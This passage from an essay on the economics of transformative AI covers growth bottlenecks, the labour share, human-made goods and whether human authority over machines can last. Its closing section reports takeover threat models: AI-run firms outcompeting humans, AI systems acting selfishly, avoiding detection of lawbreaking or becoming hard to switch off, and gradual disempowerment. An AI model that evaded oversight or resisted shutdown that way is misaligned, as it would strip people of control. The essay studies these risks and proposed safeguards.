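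Human labour also limits physical output in Kording and Marinescu's model. At the baseline values, with every worker already in the physical sector, an unlimited supply of machines would raise that sector's output only about fivefold. They assume that robots remain too expensive to replace those workers, so their economy stops short of full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) drops this restriction. Like their model, it treats physical capital and cognitive work as complements, but each machine needs only an operator, which can be a person or an AI system. Once AI can do all the essential cognitive work, investment alone can expand physical capacity. If the economy invests a fixed fraction of output in new machines, capacity then grows at a steady rate that depends on that fraction and the cost of machines.

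### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to individual tasks. They treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that output is limited by whichever tasks the economy does worst. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a fraction $s$ of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

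With $s$ and $\sigma$ both at one half, this gives a ceiling of 2, as in the worked case above. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output at $\sigma = 0.5$. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive tasks that AI could take over at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of them would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and by 238% at 0.75. A forecaster who is unsure of $\sigma$ therefore cannot say whether the effect would be modest or very large.

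These calculations assume the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. When they base the simulation on the past record of US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they instead assume that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

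Whether machines can do those last tasks also determines who earns the income. If a small fraction of tasks can never be automated, machines become so plentiful that their share of income eventually falls to zero and people receive all of it, the opposite of Restrepo's result. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. In the private-business simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so several decades of growth data might not show which case applies.

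The historical estimates behind the simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks had been automated in each period. On that basis, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, this minimum drops to 0.1 points.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of this framework but expects automation sooner, and largely for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement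 to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

### Human checking, land and energy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check what machines do. Automating a task gets cheaper as compute does, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. Suppose AI agents draft 1,000 contracts a day and a firm's lawyers can check 20. The firm can safely use only those 20, so a faster drafting agent adds nothing. The paper notes that early AI products did best where a person could judge the result in seconds, as with chat and images.

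Firms can use a contract without having anyone check it, so checking is easier to skip than a physical input such as the steel in a car. Competition pushes firms to skip it, and recorded output may then rise much faster than the output people would still want after inspecting it. There could also be fewer people able to check, because automation removes the junior jobs in which they learn to judge good work.

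Having AI do the checking may not remove the verification bottleneck because, according to the paper, AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. This is a serious problem for a medical treatment or business strategy whose faults take years to appear, but much less so for a program that clearly passes or fails its tests. The bottleneck is therefore likely to be worst where feedback is slow, and it would ease if developers learned to build checkers whose errors were independent of those made by the systems they check.

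Land and energy would remain scarce even if machines could do and check everything. In the worked case, a fixed limit on $P$ brings back the ceiling on output, and the owners of land and energy would collect most of the income. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists electric power among the constraints that may soon slow the growth of compute.

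The ultimate limit is much further away. The Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 8,500 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing at 2% a year would need that much in about 460 years, and one growing at 30% a year would need it in about 35. Greater energy efficiency could postpone either date, but very fast growth would bring the limit within the lifetimes of people now alive.

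### The 2026 dispute over diminishing returns

Some writers argue that intelligence has diminishing returns even before physical inputs run short. The economist Noah Smith collects several versions of this claim in the newsletter Noahpinion. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence measures how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that this efficiency has an upper bound. He thinks capable people may already be fairly close to that bound, which would leave little room for improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that many real-world outcomes are too random for anyone to predict much better than trained people do. They don't expect AI to forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than such people. Clifford Sosin argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new ones, so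 progress in complex systems has to wait for experiments.

Smith adds that some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days.

Still, Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously without being much wiser than a wise person. People can copy it at will. It could also gather know-how now scattered among thousands of workers, such as the small tricks that let the German company Zeiss make nearly perfect mirrors. And it might exploit patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to state, as language models did with grammar and usage. These are good reasons to expect AI to be useful, but they affect its price differently. Copying makes intelligence more abundant and therefore cheaper. Better manufacturing and new science could raise the ceiling by letting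 the same land and machines produce more.

The strongest case for high returns concerns AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on $r$, which is roughly the number of times AI efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

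Other constraints may well prevent such an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce one if useful experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments need that much. Training runs can also take three months or more, and human researchers may remain necessary for some tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI research is to accelerating by itself. A 1% improvement in algorithms affects the discovery of further improvements both directly and by making AI a more capable researcher. If the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates without extra people or chips. For that to happen, they calculate, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, must raise research productivity by at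 least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure is rising. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis.

Even an explosion in AI research would be consistent with the saturation model, because it would increase $I$ and, if $P$ lagged behind, make the price of intelligence fall sooner. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that most models of AI research measure only efficiency, which lets AI do more of the work it can already do, and leave out capability, which lets it do new tasks. Intelligence would keep its price much better if research produced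 robots that could build houses than if it produced a million more copies of a good programmer.

### Measurements that would separate the sides

A falling price for AI is poor evidence, because everyone in this dispute expects one. Other quantities are more informative.

| Quantity | If returns to intelligence fall | If they stay high |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of all intelligence, human and machine | Falls as AI gets cheaper | Holds steady or rises |
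| Growth of physical capacity | Stays near its past rate | Speeds up as AI runs construction and factories |
| Gain in AI research productivity per point of capability | Stays below 15% | Passes 15% |
| Compute needed for useful experiments | Grows in proportion to the largest training runs | Grows more slowly |
| Cost of reliably checking AI work, relative to producing it | Rises | Falls |
| Accuracy of AI on geopolitical questions | Close to that of trained people | Clearly better |

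The share of income that goes to intelligence is the most direct evidence of whether it keeps its value. If the price of intelligence halves and buyers use less than twice as much, total spending on it falls. To measure the share, statisticians would have to add the wages of people whose work could be done remotely to the income of AI systems, because otherwise a transfer of work from office staff to machines would look like a rise in the value of intelligence. A falling share would not show where the money went, since people might spend it on contests and other goods that stay scarce rather than on steel or land.

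Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the fraction of workers in intelligence jobs as an indicator for wages. In their model, automation can lower wages only if that fraction falls, although a fall does not guarantee lower wages. Government surveys of occupations could already track this fraction. AI companies hold most of the data on research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

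## Whether people will keep paying for human work

When machine-made goods get cheaper, buyers have money left over, and they may spend some of it on human-intrinsic goods such as live concerts, for which even a perfect mechanical copy is no substitute. These goods are the strongest economic reason to expect paid human work to last. They contradict Restrepo's premise that enough compute can replace any worker. If listeners insist on a human singer, compute puts no cap on the singer's wage. Taken literally, the concept of human-intrinsic goods also makes full automation impossible, since being human is part of the job. It is therefore more useful to ask what happens once machines can do everything else.

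### How a mild preference could keep the labour share high

Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, describes a consumer whose satisfaction, or *utility*, depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, $K$, and the quantity of human-provided goods, $L$:

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

This consumer cares much more about machine-made goods, which can provide up to 10 units of utility, than about human-provided goods, which can provide at most 1. Yet if the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing and the supply of human work does not, almost all of the consumer's spending eventually goes to people.

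The reason is that prices follow the value of one more unit, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine-made goods and $e^{-L}$ for human-provided ones. Multiplying each by its quantity gives total spending on it, so the labour share is

$$\frac{Le^{-L}}{Le^{-L} + 10Ke^{-K}}.$$

The supply of human work cannot grow much, because there is at most one worker per person. The table keeps this supply fixed at $L = 1$.

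| Machine-made goods ($K$) | Labour share | Price of one unit of human work, in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 150, so spending on them falls sharply. The labour share would approach 100% for any function in which the utility of machine-made goods rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.

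Human work is also a *luxury* in this economy, meaning people spend a larger fraction of their budget on it as they get richer. Suppose there are five units of machine-made goods and one of human work per person, and the average budget is 1. Someone with less than 0.38 to spend buys no human work, and someone with a very large budget spends about five sixths of it on human work.

Standard growth models miss these effects because of two simplifications. Most of them combine everything into a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into new capital at a fixed rate. The labour share can then stay high only if people remain necessary for making machines as well as consumer goods, and few buyers will care whether a human helped to build the robot that built their car. Trammell separates the two kinds of production, so that robots can build robots without help:

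$$K_{t+1} - K_t = sAK_t - \delta K_t.$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of their time that robots spend building robots, $A$ is the number each could build in a year if it did nothing else, and $\delta$ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. With $s = 0.5$, $A = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the number of robots grows by 40% a year, or tenfold in about seven years. People can still be a bottleneck in consumption, however fast the number of robots grows.

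The other simplification is to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions. Economists assume this so they can add up different goods into one total, but it rules out luxuries.

### Why the share might fall anyway

Trammell nevertheless expects human-intrinsic goods only to slow the decline of the labour share. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, flight paths for private jets and products under patent. If people valued nine other fixed goods each as much as human work, labour could never earn more than a tenth of income. Some scarce goods already make up a larger share of the economy than the performing professions. Mining accounts for 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%.

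Contests such as lawsuits, wars and advertising campaigns can also absorb spending, because success depends on having more than one's rivals. If both sides of a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but neither can cut back without falling behind. In the simplest case, doubling the total supply halves the value of each unit, so the contest keeps the same share of spending however cheap the lawyers become. Legal spending might shrink if the evidence usually decided a case once both sides had argued it well. Military spending could instead take a growing share of income if the side with the larger arsenal nearly always won.

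Some people may also have wants they can never satisfy. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who believes that creating happy artificial minds does good, and so will always have a use for more capital. Others might want a longer life or a larger mind. Suppose such wants mean that one more unit of machine-made goods is always worth at least 0.01 units of utility, a thousandth of what the first was worth. The table shows how this affects the labour share.

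| Machine-made goods | Labour share if people can have enough | Labour share if another unit is always worth at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 27% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.5% |

If wants are unlimited, labour's share of income rises above 80% before it falls, so even a long boom in human services would not prove Trammell wrong.

Only a few people need to have such wants. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argued that people who never have enough will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. If two equal fortunes grow by 5% and 2% a year, the faster-growing one makes up 95% of their combined value after a century. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could spend his fortune on human services but keeps most of it invested in Meta, which builds data centres. Saving matters because the formula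 above covers only consumption. If people spent 99% of their consumption on human services but reinvested 80% of all income in machines built by machines, the labour share would be about 20%.

The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, replied that returns on investment would fall if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, and that the rich would then consume more. This is a good argument about investors who save to spend later, but it doesn't apply to those who want to settle space or be richer than their rivals.

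Trammell's argument about time does not depend on unlimited wants. An evening at a concert is an evening not spent on something else, and machines may make the alternatives much better. A second utility function shows the effect:

$$u = (1-L)\,N(1-e^{-K}) + L.$$

Now $L$ is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided goods, and $N$ is the quality of machine-made ones. Time with people is worth 1 per unit, and time with machines is worth $N(1-e^{-K})$, which is almost exactly $N$ when machine-made goods are plentiful. People then give all their time to human-provided goods at $N = 0.9$ and none at $N = 1.1$, even if the human services are free.

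This sudden switch comes from assuming that the last hour with people is worth as much as the first. If the first hours matter most, demand fades gradually. For example, if $Q$ is the value of time with machines and $2\sqrt{L}$ replaces the final $L$, the best fraction of time to spend on human-provided goods is $1/Q^2$, which is a quarter when $Q = 2$ and 1% when $Q = 10$.

Trammell applies the same reasoning to appetite, physical stamina and space in the home. A human-cooked dinner replaces a healthier and tastier one, and a handmade chair takes the space of a more comfortable one. The argument is much weaker when a person adds something to an experience without displacing anything. For example, a print on the wall takes no time to own, and a patient has to hear a diagnosis from either a person or a machine.

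New products are another reason for doubt. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people can want only so many horses, cheeses and yurts. They could have predicted that nearly all spending would one day go to singers. That didn't happen because people invented cars, telephones and many other things that no number of horses could replace. On a smaller scale, Coca-Cola controls the supply of a drink with a very strong identity, yet Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other drinks multiplied. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, people may never reach the point where additional machine-made goods are worth almost nothing to them.

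Human work has been the main exception to this pattern because, until now, nothing else could do what human minds and hands do. Trammell doubts that simply being done by a human will protect work as well as the lack of a substitute has, but grants that it might, since people still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch machines.

### Imas and the relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about work. Imas uses the term *relational sector* for the part of the economy that supplies human-intrinsic goods and services. It covers nursing, teaching, therapy and hospitality as well as the arts.

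Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites estimates by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, with changes in relative prices explaining most of the rest. What rich people buy today may therefore indicate what most people will buy when AI has made them richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

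Imas also argues that desire for these goods is hard to satisfy, because people want what others cannot have. In experiments with Kristóf Madarász, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some people, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. Exclusivity alone does not favour human work, since a beachfront plot is exclusive too. But in an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which participants bid for art prints, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and only 21% to that of an AI-made one.

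The size of that difference is uncertain, because Imas told Patel that exclusivity made no difference to AI-made prints. On the essay's figures, if a human-made and an AI-made print were worth the same when there were many copies of each, the human-made one would be worth 19% more when there was only one copy of each. That advantage is small if human work costs many times as much as a machine's.

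Imas thinks performers are the wrong example to focus on. A doctor's job includes insurance forms, calls to drug companies and conversations with patients. Software might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. If patients would pay extra for a human to do those two things, the doctor would still have a job.

According to Imas, education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Many of them have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many would keep them after full automation. A hospital may employ a nurse to lift patients because it has no suitable robot. Imas told Patel that finding out would take surveys of what customers would pay for each service with and without a person doing each task, and that economists don't have this data.

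Imas and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to. Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy and keep the share well above zero. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected that comparing rich and poor households cannot support even this claim, because both choose from the same products. An American with $40,000 a year might have 40 times the average income of medieval England, but nobody could have predicted how that American spends money by studying a medieval lord with the same income.

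Research by Joachim Hubmer, which Trammell and Imas both cite, is consistent with either view. Hubmer found that richer US households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. The national labour share still fell, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Trammell's objection is most persuasive over a century or more, when products that nobody has thought of could dominate spending. Over the next few decades, people will still buy many of the things they buy now, so Imas's evidence is more relevant.

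A substantial labour share would not guarantee broad prosperity, since a few star entertainers could earn most of it. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* adds that people may get relational jobs through their existing relationships, which would disadvantage people with few connections.

### What happens when people learn that AI made something

Psychologists test the preference for human work by showing people the same item and changing only the description of its maker. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports the largest set of these experiments, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran them between March 2023 and June 2024, mostly with stories and poems written by ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated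 Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

The paper's *Online Appendix* reports that this penalty was about the same size when the label credited a person who had used AI. The penalty also appeared in an experiment with 1,572 participants that used prize-winning stories by human writers, so weak AI writing cannot explain it. Readers found work less authentic when they believed AI had helped to write it, and this accounted statistically for the lower ratings. The researchers had less success finding what makes the penalty larger or smaller. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty, but two follow-up experiments failed to reproduce this.

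Some studies have found no penalty for work labelled as AI. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported no meaningful effect for short stories, but Raj and colleagues withdrew it in June 2024. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the 4% gap between the human and AI labels is close to the 6.2% average, and the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. A simple penalty for AI would not easily explain why the stories with no named author scored lowest.

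The same experiment suggests that the preference comes partly from how much effort people think went into the work. Participants guessed that a story had taken about 148 minutes to write when it had a human name on it and six minutes when it had Claude's, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

The penalty extends beyond fiction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when told that AI had made them. It also cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

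Lower ratings do not necessarily mean that people will pay less, however. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a story and asked what they would give up to read the rest. According to a separate summary by Abel and Johnson, participants could give up part of their pay or do a dull transcription task. Those who believed that AI had written the story rated it lower but were willing to pay just as much and work just as long. Similarly, Raj and colleagues let 864 people forgo a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label had no effect on how many did so.

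These sums are tiny, and a short text on a screen is very different from a live concert. Imas and Mandel's participants did bid differently for human and AI work, perhaps because a print is a physical object that its owner can show to others. The evidence so far fits the view that many people say they prefer human work, but that this preference affects their spending mainly when the maker's identity is part of what they keep or display.

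A small premium today would not rule out a large one later. In Trammell's first example, one unit of human work is worth 0.1 units of machine-made goods at $K = 1$ but 810 units at $K = 10$, even though the consumer's tastes never change. Today's experiments measure the premium while machine-made goods are still scarce. They also hold quality equal, whereas the argument about time depends on machines becoming better than people.

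Evidence on advice and care is thinner. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people resist algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and that they welcome algorithmic advice in some areas but quickly abandon it after seeing a mistake. Resistance should weaken as AI improves if people object to its mistakes, but it may persist if they object to a machine being involved at all. Experiments that separate these two objections in nursing, teaching and therapy would reveal much more about future employment than further studies of poems, because far more people work in those jobs.

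### What people choose without a label

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made something. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. In every group, whatever its attitude to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

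Music streaming provides evidence on a much larger scale. The French service Deezer (2025) reported that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in late 2025, or 34% of all uploads. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports for the company that the number had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026, and that AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Yet they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If this still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

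These figures have explanations other than a preference for human musicians. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. It also believes that most uploaders are seeking fraudulent royalties, so the number of uploads mainly shows how cheap the tracks are to make. New songs by unknown human musicians probably attract few listeners too. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks of the same age that had received the same promotion.

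Other data from Deezer suggest that people accept AI music when they do not recognise it. In its 2025 survey, 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from a real one. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Earlier in the year, the figure was 43%, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. Yet 74% of streaming users in the 2026 survey thought their playlists contained no such music. One track is a low threshold, and Deezer has a reason to publicise the problem because it sells its detection technology to other companies. Still, many listeners clearly have AI music without knowing it.

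A preference for human work can therefore raise human incomes only if buyers can tell who did the work. Concert audiences can see the performers, at least until robots can pass for people. Buyers of recordings, novels and online advice depend on labels, and sellers of AI work have a reason to leave them off. About 80% of people in the 2026 survey wanted labels on AI music. If neither law nor technology can make labels reliable, human-intrinsic demand may survive mostly in work done face to face.

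Imas also cites Starbucks, a face-to-face service business that moved away from automation. The company tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more machinery, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seating with persuading customers to stay. This is encouraging for human workers, but it shows only what one company believed about its present customers, many of whom remember cafes as places run by people.

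### People who grow up with AI

Nearly everyone in these studies formed their tastes before generative AI was common. In 2075, anyone who was an adult when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will be at least 70. A forecast for that year is therefore mostly about people who grew up with capable AI or have not yet been born.

So far, familiarity has not made people much fonder of AI's creative work. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty persisted throughout their 15 months of experiments, and neither age nor experience with AI tools consistently changed it. In the surveys Wendel describes, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times rose 12 points to 84% between 2025 and 2026, while the share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points to 37%.

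Other results suggest that tastes could change. Todasco and Cesare found that participants with a favourable view of AI were about as willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written as one labelled as human-written. In Brazil, 61% of people thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed. If attitudes differ this much between countries, they could also differ between generations, so a year of growing hostility among adults is weak evidence of how children who learn to read with an AI tutor will feel.

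Researchers could measure generational change by asking, say, 20-year-olds in 2026, 2036 and 2046 to bid for comparable human and AI services. A steady fall in the premium for human services would suggest that the preference is specific to people who grew up without AI. The researchers would have to adjust for improvements in AI and for rising incomes, since either could change the bids even if tastes stayed the same.

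Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might protect the preference, because people who value human company are more likely to find partners and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Timing is a bigger problem, because a century contains only about four human generations, and natural selection usually needs much longer to change a population noticeably. Culture can change within one generation.

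Some future buyers may not be human. Patel noted that people would buy some of their goods from machines, but machines running their own economy would have no reason to buy coffee from a human barista. Imas agreed that there was no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with people. Labour income would then depend on humans' share of total spending. If AI systems could own property and accounted for 90% of spending, and none of it went to people, the labour share could not exceed 10%, even if humans spent all their money on one another.

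## Whether a division between humans and machines can stay stable

Economic models take as given who may own property, who governs and who counts as human. One way to forecast these things is to ask which arrangements would last once the world reached them, without trying to predict how it would get there. In the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball always settles in a slot even though nobody can predict its course.

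Suppose that each year humans have a 1% chance of losing authority over machines and, once they have lost it, a 0.1% chance of regaining it. Over many thousands of years, they would hold authority about 9% of the time, whether or not they started with it. If the two chances were swapped, they would hold it about 91% of the time. The long-run share depends only on these two chances, but a century is too short to reach it. In the first case, humans who start with authority still have a 39% chance of holding it after 100 years.

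Writers who reason this way disagree about which arrangements can be stable. Some think competition would remove humans from authority, and some expect humans and machines to merge. Others think AI could make almost any arrangement permanent, including a strict boundary between the two.

### How competition could end human authority

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that together produce natural selection in any population, biological or not: members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can easily meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new systems from old ones or imitate rivals' systems, and customers adopt some far more widely than others.

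The same conditions hold for the organisations that use AI. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the general description of selection. If each variant copies itself faithfully, the average value of a trait $z$ changes in each round by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is the factor by which a variant grows, $\bar w$ is the average of that factor, and the covariance measures how closely growth and the trait go together.

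Suppose that firms in which a person approves every major decision grow by 5% a year, while firms that leave those decisions to AI grow by 10%. The first group begins with 99% of output. Its share falls by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year and is still 91% after 50 years. It reaches one half after about 99 years, when it is falling by more than a percentage point a year. If the AI-run firms grew by 25% a year instead, the first group's share would reach one half after 26 years. A small, steady growth advantage could therefore end human authority while barely affecting the statistics for decades.

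Hendrycks also describes how firms might come to delegate so much. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months without needing to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the system bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that it can pursue those goals. One objection is that mixed groups of people and AI might decide better than AI alone, since varied groups often outperform individuals. Hendrycks replies that, just as adding toddlers would not improve a jury, adding people would not improve decisions once AI was better at every kind of thinking.

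Armies face a harsher version of the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't. If they consider defeat as bad as losing control, they will use the weapons, even though both sides would be safer if neither did.

Hendrycks also argues that the AI systems that spread will be selfish, meaning that they spread their own designs at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and a system that runs part of a power grid is harder to switch off than one that doesn't. The claim about selfishness is less secure than the one about delegation, because people could choose to copy only obedient AI, just as farmers have bred cattle for docility. Hendrycks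 replies that people can select only for systems that *appear* useful and honest. But humans could lose authority even if every system were obedient, because the AI-run firms in the example need only grow faster.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI systems are not selfish. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them with votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions need people to run. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to obey orders and officials to apply the law, and any of them can refuse. If AI replaced them, the government could afford to ignore them. Votes and purchases would also have less influence, because the government would depend less on citizens' cooperation and citizens would have less money to spend. Other incentives, such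 as profit or military strength, would then shape institutions, and AI would pursue them more effectively than people do. Eventually, people might be unable to get enough resources to survive.

The nearest thing to evidence for this comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so none of these cases shows what would happen to a state that needed neither.

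The paper also identifies a problem with the usual remedy for lost wages, which is for governments to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state once it had stopped depending on them. The payments would protect living standards but do nothing to ensure that human authority survives, which would matter more once people relied on them.

These arguments indicate the direction of change but not its timing. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Such a forecast requires assumptions about how fast AI will progress and how large its advantage will be, which the logic of selection does not supply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios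 for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. This criticism is reasonable because advanced chips depend on long supply chains and fairly stable governments, so a society in serious disorder might be unable to keep automating.

### What could keep humans in charge

Laws can slow selection or even reverse it. In the example above, a tax that cut the growth of AI-run firms from 10% to 4% would let firms with human approval outgrow them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue, but predicts that such measures would mostly be stopgaps. The more a rule reduces wealth, the more people gain by evading it, and countries without the rule would grow faster than those with it.

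Legal limits on AI, such as a ban on owning property, are easier to enforce than a requirement that humans hold authority over decisions. A land registry shows whether the owner of a field is a person, although that person may be fronting for an AI system. But there is no similar record of whether an official thought about a decision before signing it. A country might therefore keep AI from owning anything but fail to keep humans in charge.

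International agreement would deal with the problem of faster-growing rivals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that nobody build AGI or superintelligence, which would remove the competitor instead of restraining it. But each country would want proof that the others were complying before it gave up an advantage, which is the same difficulty Hendrycks's commanders face.

Countries that fall behind may not disappear, however. Selection removes a way of life only if those who follow it die out, are conquered or copy the winners. Suppose two countries start with equal output, but one insists on human decisions and grows by 5% a year while the other grows by 10%. After a century, the first country produces about 130 times as much as it did at the start, but only about 1% as much as its rival. If it can still defend itself, its people remain in charge at home. MacAskill calls a world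 in which defence is much easier than attack *defence-dominant*, and thinks that technology could make this condition permanent, especially between distant star systems. In such a world, human authority might have almost no influence on the average but still survive somewhere, so forecasters need to say whether they are predicting the average or survival anywhere.

AI systems trained to defer to people could make human control less burdensome. Hendrycks discusses an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions an AI system is considering. For systems that lack one, Hendrycks suggests a coalition of cooperative AI systems that would restrain any that tried to seize power. This works only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and act fast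 enough to keep up with other machines.

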